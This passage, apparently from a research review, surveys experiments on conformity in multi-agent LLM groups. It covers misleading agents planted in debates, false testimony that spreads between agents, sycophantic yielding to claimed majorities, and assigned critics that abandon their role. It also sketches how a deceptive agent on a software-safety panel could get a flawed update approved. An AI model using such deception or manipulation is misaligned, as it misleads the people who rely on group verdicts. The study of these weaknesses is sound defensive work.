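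Kumarappan and Mujoo tested how much influence a majority has when its members are unnamed. In their main experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, yield was 75.75 percent when the user's turn included three named peers and a closing statement that all three agreed. When the prompt kept the closing statement but called the peers only "Perspective 1", "Perspective 2" and "Perspective 3", yield was 81 percent. Without names or the closing statement, it was 35.75 percent.

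For Llama, hiding the names did not weaken the apparent agreement. The closing statement had a much larger effect, though much of it may have come from stating the answer rather than from claiming agreement. Each named argument began by stating the wrong answer, and the unnamed ones left that sentence out, so the closing statement also told the model the answer. When Kumarappan and Mujoo ended the unnamed version with "The correct answer is", followed by the wrong letter, yield was 69.75 percent. The claim that all three perspectives agreed added about 11 points.

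The effect of removing the names varied between models. With the closing statement in place, it lowered yield from 87.2 to 56.8 percent in Mistral 7B but raised it from 15.2 to 24.5 percent in Gemma 2 9B. It made little difference in Qwen 2.5 7B, which rarely yielded in either case.

These comparisons also depend on the forced opening that Kumarappan and Mujoo used to measure yield. Without it, Llama's three rates all fell between 44 and 47 percent. Kumarappan and Mujoo plausibly attribute this to a calibration problem in the second measurement, but the result still makes the size of the closing statement's effect less certain.

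Anonymity may even weaken another defense, a system prompt telling the model to be skeptical of claims about what other models or sources had said. When the peers had names, this instruction cut how often Llama yielded to the wrong answer from 75.75 to 10.75 percent. When the perspectives were unnamed and the prompt ended with the claim that "3 out of 3 sources say" the wrong answer was right, the instruction cut the rate only from 82.25 to 36.75 percent.

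### One vote, several identities, or the summary

A misleading agent that has one vote and can't speak first has little power over the other members, but it can still decide a close vote. In He and colleagues' panels, 39 percent of the final votes were two to one, so either member of the majority could have reversed the result by switching sides.

If the group records a first vote and then talks, the misleading agent can still try to persuade the others, but the record at least shows whether votes changed. Suppose the software panel first votes four to one that the update is unsafe, and after discussion votes five to none that it is safe. Someone who saw only the second vote would be reassured and wouldn't know to ask why four members changed their minds. They might have believed a fluent lie, or learned a decisive fact that only one member had known. The change is a reason to check the argument,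 but it doesn't by itself justify restoring the first result.

Extra identities defeat both defenses, much as they would in an anonymous online vote among people. In the version of the model without labels, suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, and adds 1 for every answer it reads, including its own right answer. One wrong answer from a misleading agent lowers the first agent's belief in the right answer from 70 to 67 percent, and five copies lower it to 50 percent. Here too, the operator can prevent this by checking identities.

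Invented voices also make a false claim of agreement more convincing. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, the model saw three perspectives and yielded more often to "3 out of 3 sources" than to "100 out of 100 sources", to which it yielded 64.75 percent of the time. However, the model was not very strict about such claims, since it yielded 54.5 percent of the time even to the impossible "4 out of 3 sources".

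Whoever writes the summary can add a line like that without creating extra agents. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, groups that worked through a central agent were the least accurate, although nobody was trying to mislead them. On arithmetic, the Qwen groups were right 43 percent of the time after two rounds with a central agent, compared with 81 percent for one agent alone.

For multiple-choice questions, an ordinary program can collect and count the agents' first answers, so the group doesn't need a summary. When the answers are free text, someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. If an AI agent does this, it can merge an objection into the majority's view or split the votes for the right answer between two wordings.

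## Experiments on groups of different models

Separate votes stop agents from copying one another, but they don't help when the agents make the same mistakes on their own. Copies of one model are especially prone to this. As Zhu and colleagues point out, copies share all their parameters, so their answers differ only because the program picks words partly at random. If the model misreads a line of code, most of its copies on the software panel will probably misread it too, and an argument that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. Panels of different models are an attempt to avoid both problems.

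*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 among repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula for the effective number of voters, nine copies of one model would count as 1.2 independent voters and nine different models as 2.1. In a vote of three, different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best single model.

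The gain depended on the models being about equally good. Chen also tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On hard exam questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

### Mistakes that cross company lines

A correlation of 0.42 is still far from independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, pairs did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Pairs from the same company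 agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 percent, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. If they agree on 90 percent instead, the simplest version of the measure gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy, compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers,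 and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Choosing models from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three pairs with the most correlated errors all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the correlation must come from some questions being hard for everyone, but groups of people labeling the same material had about twice as many effective votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters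 is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Even when mixing does lower the correlation, the models may share almost as many errors as before. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both models accept 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. If the less correlated partner accepts 25 percent of false claims instead of 20, the figure goes back up to 9.5 percent.

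Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families of open models. They used a simple classifier to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether the model represented a claim as true. Pairs within a family accepted the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

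Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2 percent). A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Voting could not have produced the right answer to those 17 problems. At least one model chose correctly on every multiple-choice science question, perhaps by luck, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on the same ten. Someone who wanted to steer a mixed panel could look for such a question instead of placing an agent on the panel.

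### Adding an honest or misleading model

Mixing models also gives inconsistent results in debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams combining two small models did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons. One pairing, however, scored 62 percent on hard arithmetic, while the two models' own teams scored 39 and 21 percent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed groups usually did no better than the best uniform group.

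*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading agent, which none of the comparisons above included. Three agents debated each question, revising their first answers four times. The main experiment used 262 hard mathematics problems, and the uniform group was three copies of Llama 3.1 70B. In the mixed groups, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced one copy. It either tried to answer correctly or had instructions to mislead. The misleading version received a plausible wrong answer in advance and had to defend it with brief reasoning and without hedging.

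Nilayam and colleagues' main measure is the harmful-revision rate. Of all the times an honest agent changes its answer after first reading the others, it is the share in which the new answer is wrong. This includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows the results for the Llama agents:

| Measure | Three Llamas | Two Llamas, honest gpt-oss | Two Llamas, misleading gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
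| Answers changed after first exchange | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Answers changed to a right one | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Answers changed to a wrong one | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy before discussion | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy at the end | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

The honest newcomer raised the Llamas' accuracy by 27 points, to 71 percent, and the misleading one lowered it to 22 percent. The Llamas gave up good answers for the misleading newcomer's about as readily as they gave up bad ones for the honest newcomer's. A vote on first answers would have protected them from the misleading newcomer, but it would also have prevented the improvement.

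The uniform group may be a weak baseline. Nilayam and colleagues set the randomness of the answers to its minimum, so the three copies of Llama probably gave the same first answer most of the time, which left little to discuss.

GPT-4.1 was much steadier. On the same problems, its harmful-revision rate was 73.6 percent in the uniform group, 58.8 percent with an honest gpt-oss and 75.7 percent with a misleading one. Its final accuracy, in the same order, was 74.8, 81.4 and 74.5 percent. On school arithmetic, a very small Llama model had a harmful-revision rate of 84.0 percent in the uniform group, 74.9 percent when two copies were joined by an honest Gemma 2B, also a small model, and 86.8 percent when the Gemma was misleading. Final accuracy in these groups was 40.1, 43.7 and 33.2 percent.

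### How likely betrayal has to be

Someone building a panel may not know whether an outside model is honest. Let q be the probability that it is misleading. Call the improvement from an honest model the bonus and the damage from a misleading one the penalty, both compared with the uniform group. Adding the model then changes the result on average by

(1 − q) × bonus − q × penalty

which is positive as long as q is below bonus/(bonus + penalty). For the Llamas, Nilayam and colleagues calculate a bonus of 53.9 points on the harmful-revision rate and a penalty of 0.9, so the break-even probability is 53.9/54.8, or 0.98. Taken at face value, this means that adding gpt-oss is worthwhile even if it is almost certainly hostile.

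The same calculation on final accuracy gives a bonus of 29.3 points, a penalty of 20.0 and a break-even probability of 0.59:

| Original agents | Break-even on harmful revision | Break-even on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Small Llama, school arithmetic | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The two measures differ so much because the harmful-revision rate is the share of changes that are harmful, regardless of how many changes there are. The Llamas changed to a wrong answer more than three times as often with the misleading agent as without it, but the rate hardly moved because 89 percent of the uniform group's few changes were already harmful. The penalty on this measure therefore could not have exceeded 10.9 points. Even if every change had been harmful, the break-even probability would still have been 0.83.

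Final accuracy is the better guide for someone who has to act on the answer, but it also needs care. GPT-4.1's 0.96 depends on a penalty of only 0.3 points, and a penalty of 2 points would lower it to 0.77. These accuracies also cover only the original agents. If the panel votes, the newcomer votes too. When the newcomer is a liar, both Llamas would have to be right for the majority to be right, which can happen on at most 22 percent of the problems.

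The calculation gives equal weight to losing a right answer and gaining one. If installing a flawed update is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a panel might multiply the penalty by ten, which would lower the Llamas' break-even probability from 0.59 to 0.13. The calculation also assumes that a misleading agent lies on every question, including the ones used to test it.

### When the liar is already there

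Nilayam and colleagues also asked whether an honest agent running a different model protects a group that already contains a misleading agent. They started with two honest copies of a model and a misleading third copy, then replaced one of the honest copies with an honest gpt-oss. In this experiment they measured the flip rate, which is the share of questions that at least one honest agent got wrong at the end, out of those that every honest agent answered correctly at first.

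| Honest agents | No misleading agent | Misleading copy | Misleading copy, honest gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Nilayam and colleagues used 682 science problems from the SciBench collection. The flip rate fell in all three settings when gpt-oss joined the group, and for the Llama models it fell below the rate in the group with no liar.

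The misleading copy of GPT-4.1 seems to have had almost no effect on average accuracy in mathematics, but compared with the honest group, it turned 78 final answers from right to wrong and another 78 from wrong to right. In some debates it anchored the others on its false answer, and in others it seems to have kept them from talking themselves out of a correct one. Making its argument more elaborate had no consistent effect, although a fluent argument for a wrong number may be unusually easy to check.

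The earlier comparison scored only the original agents. We can tell because the Llamas' accuracy before discussion was 43.8 percent, and including gpt-oss would have made it about 56. In this comparison, the flip rate includes gpt-oss as one of the two honest agents. Because gpt-oss is much stronger and probably less likely to give up a right answer, the flip rate could fall even if the remaining Llama were no safer than before.

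This can't be the whole explanation for the Llamas. If at least one of two Llamas flipped on 30.8 percent of the questions, each must have flipped on at least 15.4 percent on average. After the swap, the remaining Llama flipped on at most 6.1 percent. (The two sets of questions differ somewhat, because the second includes only those that gpt-oss also got right at first.) The same bounds allow a small improvement for GPT-4.1 on SciBench, from at least 3.7 percent to at most 2.6. On mathematics, the remaining copy may not have improved at all.

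### A different model or a better one

It is unclear whether gpt-oss helped because it came from a different model family or because it was more accurate. Groups of gpt-oss copies got 80 percent of the hard mathematics problems right, while groups of Llama copies got 44 percent. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a newcomer from another family that is no more accurate than the original agents, and a more accurate newcomer from the same family. It would have to test an honest and a misleading version of each newcomer and score only the original agents.

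In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) compared nine pairings of original agents and newcomers. They measured how much more the original agents improved after one exchange than they did in a uniform group. This extra gain averaged 0.5 points in the three pairings where the newcomer was weaker and 9.6 points in the six where it was stronger, so adding a different model helped very little unless that model was better.

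The gain was roughly proportional to the newcomer's accuracy advantage multiplied by reception, which is Nilayam and colleagues' term for the share of an agent's wrong answers that it corrects when the newcomer starts out right. Some of this pattern is built in, since a more accurate newcomer has more corrections to offer. A better test kept the small Qwen 2.5 7B as the original agent and changed only the newcomer. Qwen gained 7.9 points with Gemma 3 12B, which was 9 points more accurate, and 16.9 points with gpt-oss, which was 21.5 points more accurate. The second gain was close to the 15.1 points that the rule predicted. Reception was about 60 percent in both cases.

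Qwen also debated with Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model from its own family with a 7-point advantage, and gained 3.4 points. It gained about half as much per point of advantage as it did with Gemma, so Gemma's different family may have helped. But reception was too uncertain in this comparison to distinguish the two newcomers, and the larger Qwen had no misleading version.

The same advantage makes a misleading newcomer more dangerous. After one exchange, weaker newcomers told to mislead made the original agents abandon correct answers only 0.4 percentage points more often than in a uniform group, while stronger ones did so 10.2 points more often. Weaker newcomers could still do harm over more rounds. On a set of multi-step factual questions, a misleading Qwen 7B had lowered the stronger Gemma 3 12B's score 4.5 points by the last round, and a misleading copy of Gemma had lowered it 9.5 points.

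If the benefit comes mostly from a stronger member, the designer could ask that member alone. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could compare the two, the group's majority never did better than the strongest member's best round. In the nine pairings with a stronger newcomer from the extended set, debate used between 41 and 87 times as much text as asking the newcomer once, and even the group's best round beat that single answer in only three pairings. Relying on one model is risky if that model might be the misleading one, but these debates offered little protection against a misleading member. With a misleading gpt-oss on the panel, the two Qwens ended up 6 points less accurate than a group of Qwens alone.

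A stronger model can also lead a group when no answer is correct. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents play a game in which they repeatedly met in pairs and one told the other a meaningless five-letter label. A strong, a medium and a weak model from the same family each ran a third of the agents, and each model began with its own label. In all seven families tested, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. When the three models were nearly equal in size and came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of the games, close to chance. The stronger models seem to have won because they more consistently chose the label that was most common in their memory. A strong misleading agent on the software panel might therefore have the most influence on matters of convention, such as how serious a flaw must be to delay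 an update.

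## Experiments on agents assigned to disagree

Even a panel of different models can agree on a wrong answer. A designer can ensure that at least one agent objects by assigning it to dissent. That agent should be easier to keep in the role than a human devil's advocate, who may give it up to avoid being disliked.

### An extra wrong answer

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, which Soffer and colleagues cite, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a very simple devil's advocate. They gave four small models questions that each had answered correctly alone, this time showing them the same wrong answer from several other participants. The devil's advocate was one more participant, who gave a different wrong answer and no argument. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which had conformed a lot, conformed clearly less with this dissenter present. The effect was smaller in Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B,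 which had conformed little without it. The dissenter also reduced conformity on matters of opinion, where an extreme dissenter had done little to reduce it in people.

Hussain and Nielbo repeated the test on their 23 models, most of them much larger, and found almost no benefit. On the broad exam questions, the models kept 1.5 percentage points more of their right answers, which could be chance, and 14 of the 23 kept fewer. When the other peers were right, the devil's advocate's wrong answer made the models accept 3.7 points fewer corrections. A correct dissenter helped these models, so Hussain and Nielbo conclude that disagreement without useful content doesn't help a model keep its right answers. The original result may still hold for the models Zhu and colleagues tested, since the two teams used different models and prompts, but a bare wrong answer is a poor defense in general.

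### Ways to instruct a critic

Most assigned dissenters also argue. The simplest design is a standing instruction to criticize. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), the critic has instructions to point out errors of fact or reasoning in another agent's answers, but none to say whether it agrees with them. The designers hoped this deliberate bias would make the agents examine one another's reasoning more closely.

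Another design brings in the critic only when the others agree too easily. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built such a critic, the Catfish Agent, for medical questions. A moderator agent rates the difficulty of each case and, for moderately hard ones, recruits several agents as medical experts, who each propose a diagnosis and then discuss the case. The Catfish Agent looks for weak reasoning and missed alternatives. It asks a gentle question if the experts are just beginning to converge, and challenges them outright if they have all agreed quickly and uncritically. Wang and colleagues varied the tone because the experts may ignore a weak objection, while a strong one can derail the discussion.

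On hard medical exam questions, agents built on GPT-4o were right 36 percent of the time without the critic, 45 percent with a critic whose tone didn't vary, and 50 percent with the full design. The number of moderately hard cases that ended without real discussion fell from 21 of 34 to 6 of 35. These samples are small, and the moderator rated the questions again in each run, so the groups weren't discussing the same cases.

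The choice of questions also favored the critic. Without the critic, the system got 64 percent of them wrong, so an agent that challenged every diagnosis would usually have been challenging a mistake. On questions a panel normally gets right, the same agent would mostly challenge correct answers.

A designer can also vary how readily every agent agrees. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, wrote eight system prompts for this. At one end is a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and at the other a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. They tried combinations of these prompts in five-round debates. The table gives the accuracy of pairs of agents on 1,221 common-sense questions:

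| Pair | No special prompts | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3 32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

Groups made up of peacemakers tended to do worst. Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers and troublemakers because most of their best groups were mixtures, but the evidence is weak. The best pair of Qwens answered only three more questions correctly than a pair with no special prompts, and the best of 45 combinations would probably score slightly higher by luck. The best Qwen–Llama pair consisted of two troublemakers. Qwen alone scored 85.5 percent, more than any of these pairs. The prompts mattered more on harder exam questions, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama were up to 5.9 points apart. The results are a good reason not to tell agents to please one another, but they don't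 establish which mix is best. The experiments also didn't test an agent that must always disagree, since even a troublemaker may agree.

### Critics that change sides

An agent with orders to object may not follow them. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, tested this in a system that rates political statements. One agent has to criticize each statement, another has to be balanced, and a third has to interpret it charitably. All of them receive a fact-check report. Dietrich ran the critical and charitable roles five times on each of 30 statements and had another model, Mistral Large, judge whether each text attacked the statement, defended it or stayed neutral. The table shows how often the agents kept to their roles, depending on how well the statement scored for factual quality:

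| Factual score | Critic (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Charitable agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | no cases |
| −1 | 78% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% (two runs) | 51% |
| +1 | 0% | 100% |
| +2 | 0% | no cases |

In all 54 runs with a positive score, the critic defended the statement rather than just softening its criticism. Claude likewise often attacked statements that it was supposed to interpret charitably. Mistral Large kept the charitable role in 67 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for Claude, and when it failed, it more often became neutral than changed sides. But Mistral Large was also the judge, so its own result needs some caution.

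The real pattern is probably less clear than the table suggests. Each agent assigned the factual score itself, in the same run, so an agent that had switched to defending a statement may also have scored it higher. The critic also kept its role more often in the full system, which used different instructions, doing so in 80 percent of runs. Still, Dietrich's results suggest that a model's view of the facts can override its assigned role.

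If the software panel rightly agrees that an update is safe, its critic may join the majority. This avoids a pointless argument, but an operator who expected to hear the case against the update gets another endorsement instead. The greater danger is that the critic may also join a majority that is wrong, because it shares the error that misled the others or has read the same falsified test report. An operator who relies on a critic should therefore check what it actually argued.

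### What an objection is worth

A critic that never abandons its role has the opposite weakness. Like an appointed human critic, it objects whether the consensus is right or wrong, so its objection alone gives the panel no evidence either way. The strength of an observation as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the consensus is wrong divided by its probability if the consensus is right. Multiplying the earlier odds of an error by this ratio gives the new odds.

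Suppose the panel has agreed that an update is safe, and that such verdicts are wrong 20 percent of the time. The odds of a flaw are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. These are invented but plausible figures for what might happen next:

| Observation | If flawed | If safe | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic objects, as instructed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Its argument sounds plausible | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
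| It finds an input that crashes the software | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% |
| It searches and finds no such input | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 9% |

A critic helps a panel most by looking for evidence that the other members can check, such as a crash they can reproduce, and the panel should ask for that. A plausible argument adds little, because a capable model can write one against almost any answer. Even a failed search is useful, since it gives the panel a reason to be more confident in the answer.

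A critic that is free to agree is more informative. If it objects 90 percent of the time when the consensus is wrong and 20 percent of the time when the consensus is right, it is 4.5 times as likely to object to a wrong consensus as to a right one. Its objection then raises the chance of a flaw to 53 percent, and its silence lowers it to 3 percent.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives some support for weighing evidence in this way. It describes AgentAuditor, a program that finds where the agents' reasoning diverges and examines the evidence at those points. On school math problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an AI judge. When the majority was right, it kept the right answer 97 percent of the time. At these rates,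 the audit corrects more answers than it spoils if a correct minority has been outvoted in more than about 4 percent of the cases it examines. The agents disagreed without being assigned to, however, so such an audit can't help a panel that is unanimously wrong.

### AI critics in human groups

An AI critic can also join a group of people so that they don't have to criticize one another. In 2024 Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin gave human teams an AI devil's advocate for risk prediction tasks. According to the summary in Han and Martelaro's *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), the teams examined the information more carefully, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.

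In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that members had to pool information only some of them held to identify the best candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 could respond to new messages by summarizing the conversation, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for an alternative if everyone was agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of these groups, compared with 32.6 percent of the groups without AI. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

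This is strong evidence for the three interventions combined but not for the critic alone, because nobody tested them separately. Part of the gain may also come from greater agreement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the AI made unanimous votes more likely. The AI may sometimes have helped win over a last holdout. The groups didn't start with a wrong majority, because each member's own information favored a different candidate.

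Other researchers have used AI critics to help a junior member who disagrees with senior colleagues. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". On average, though, juniors felt only slightly safer, and the difference could be due to chance.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) proposed that the junior send a dissenting opinion privately to the AI, which would reword it and post it as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 96 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. The researchers randomly assigned the roles and told the seniors that they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The AI also wrote counterarguments of its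 own, so that the seniors couldn't tell which messages came from the junior.

The method backfired. On a seven-point scale, juniors rated their psychological safety at 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI only wrote its own counterarguments, and 3.17 when it also passed on their views. Their satisfaction with the process rose from 3.79 without AI to 4.92 when the AI only wrote its own counterarguments, but fell to 2.92 when it also passed on their views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". Across the experiment, about 80 percent of decisions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

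The likelihood ratio suggests why this kind of anonymity makes an objection less persuasive. A junior who risks a bonus to object gives the seniors a reason to reconsider. The AI protected the junior by hiding that objection among automatic ones, but this also kept the seniors from seeing that someone meant it.

A written procedure may achieve much of what a critic does. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to revise a plan for a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. Some students reflected on their plan unaided, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI agent that raised those people's objections. Students who used the written steps or the agent reconsidered more and made more improvements than those who reflected unaided. The agent raised more conflicting points of view than the written steps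 did, and led students to generate and discard more ideas.

### How an assigned dissenter fails

If the panel's consensus is right 80 percent of the time, four out of five objections from a critic that always objects are false alarms, which can overturn right answers. Hussain and Nielbo found that a single wrong peer overturned 11.2 percent of a model's right answers on the broad exam questions, 36.5 percent on difficult science questions and 42.5 percent on obscure facts. The effect should be smaller in a panel where other members support the right answer. Calling the critic only after quick agreement leads to fewer objections, but agents also agree quickly on easy questions.

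People and agents may also learn to ignore a critic, or never listen to it at all. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents facing a wrong majority corrected themselves between 3.6 and 34.4 percent of the time, depending on the model. Dissent may also have little effect on reasoning models, which readily adopted the majority's answer in Mansuri and colleagues' panels. Wang and colleagues' system can end the discussion after two consecutive challenges change nothing, so a stubborn group can outlast its critic.

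Córdova and colleagues' system is more likely to send a devil's-advocate message when nobody has objected. A manipulator's accomplice might therefore prevent one by raising a weak objection and then withdrawing it.

A single compromised critic may not be enough to mislead a group. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), most models withstood one or two agents giving wrong answers, but their accuracy collapsed once three formed a majority. However, a critic often has more influence than an ordinary member. The Catfish Agent can advise the moderator, which makes the final decision, so a compromised version could argue against a correct diagnosis after the experts had finished. A compromised critic could also do harm by staying silent. In the example above, a trusted critic's silence lowered the estimated chance of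 a flaw from 20 to 3 percent, which could help get the update installed.

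## Tests with an agent that tries to mislead the group

Most conformity experiments used scripted wrong answers that stayed the same whatever the subject said. A misleading agent can read an honest member's objection and reply to it in the next round. It may also claim to know something that nobody else can check. The misleading models that Nilayam and colleagues added to mixed panels could argue, but every agent on those panels had the whole question and could work out the answer alone.

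### False testimony

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 120 short stories, each with five characters who move an object from place to place. Each character is present for only some of the moves. Five copies of a model play the characters and have to say where the object ended up, which they can work out by pooling what they saw. Two of them saw the last move. In half of the runs, one of those two knows the right answer and tries to keep the group from finding it.

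The agents first answer privately from what they saw themselves, then read one another's testimony and answer again, and then discuss the question for three rounds. Yan and colleagues ran every story with an honest group and with one misleading agent, using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5. They left that agent out of the count, in the honest runs too, and counted a majority when three of the other four agreed. The right answer won a majority in 72.5 percent of the honest runs and 14.2 percent of the runs with a misleading agent. In about half of the failures with a misleading agent, the majority chose that agent's answer, and in the other half no answer won a majority. Grok did best of the three models in honest groups and worst in groups with a misleading agent.

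A separate vote before discussion can't help here, because it protects what members already know and these members didn't yet know the answer. More than three quarters of their first private answers were "unknown", about 7 percent were right, and no group had a majority for the right answer. Even the agents who saw the last move couldn't know that it was the last.

Ending the discussion early wouldn't have helped much either, because about 85 percent of the final gap between honest and misled groups was already there after the agents had read the testimony once, before any discussion.

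The three agents who hadn't seen the last move mentioned the honest witness's testimony about as often as the false testimony, but 70.7 percent of their statements endorsed the false account and only 25.4 percent the true one. The false account also spread more easily. Of the agents who had drawn only on the true testimony in the first round, 82.9 percent had also picked up the false testimony by the second. Only 38.3 percent of those who started with the false testimony picked up the true one. Fewer than 45 percent of the agents who had picked up both voted for the right answer.

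By the third round, agents who relied only on the false testimony were on average 2.7 steps away from its source, compared with 1.3 for the true testimony. Many were repeating what another agent had said about the false testimony. A reader who counts these repetitions as separate confirmations will greatly overestimate the support for it.

The agents' mistakes may have been reasonable. In a third of the stories, the false testimony added a move after the real last one. This didn't contradict the honest witness, so an agent that believed both witnesses would reach the wrong answer. False testimony did the most damage in these stories. The models also ran with reasoning set to low or off, and they might have caught some of the other lies with more careful reasoning.

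In a further test with GPT-5.5, the agent with the misleading role left before the discussion. If it left without giving any testimony, the other four reached the right majority in 93 of the 120 stories, so they usually didn't need its evidence. If it gave its false testimony and then left, they reached it in only 37, close to the result when it stayed and argued. Removing a misleading agent is therefore not enough once the others have read its testimony. The group would also have to discard what the agent told them, including the parts that others have since repeated.

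Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a wrong majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but they found the right answer no more often. When they joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90 percent, but right ones also became rarer. The observers seldom endorsed either account, so they mostly replaced wrong answers with indecision. If an update waits when the software panel can't agree, indecision would stop someone who wants a flawed update installed but help someone who wants to block a good one.

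### Facts that disappear

A group can also lose evidence that nobody has contradicted. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background of news stories and moral dilemmas into short facts and had GPT-5 mark as critical those whose omission could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After every round, an AI judge checked which facts still appeared in the agents' statements.

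After three rounds, between 21.7 and 72.4 percent of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's statement, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whom. Some loss is normal when a model rewrites its own text, but discussion made it much worse. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2 percent of the critical facts over three rounds without interaction and 67.8 percent when all the agents read one another. Meanwhile, the agents' positions grew more alike. (An agent may still remember a fact that it has stopped mentioning, but anyone who reads only the final statements won't see it.)

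Telling agents to be stubborn preserved much more disagreement but hardly any more facts, so an operator can't take continued disagreement as a sign that a group has kept its evidence. Mixing models didn't clearly help either. A group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7 percent for a group of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models slows the loss of facts, but the mixed group may have done better than the GPT group only because it contained better models. In their main experiment, all-Gemini groups kept 64.8 percent and all-Qwen groups kept 71.5 percent.

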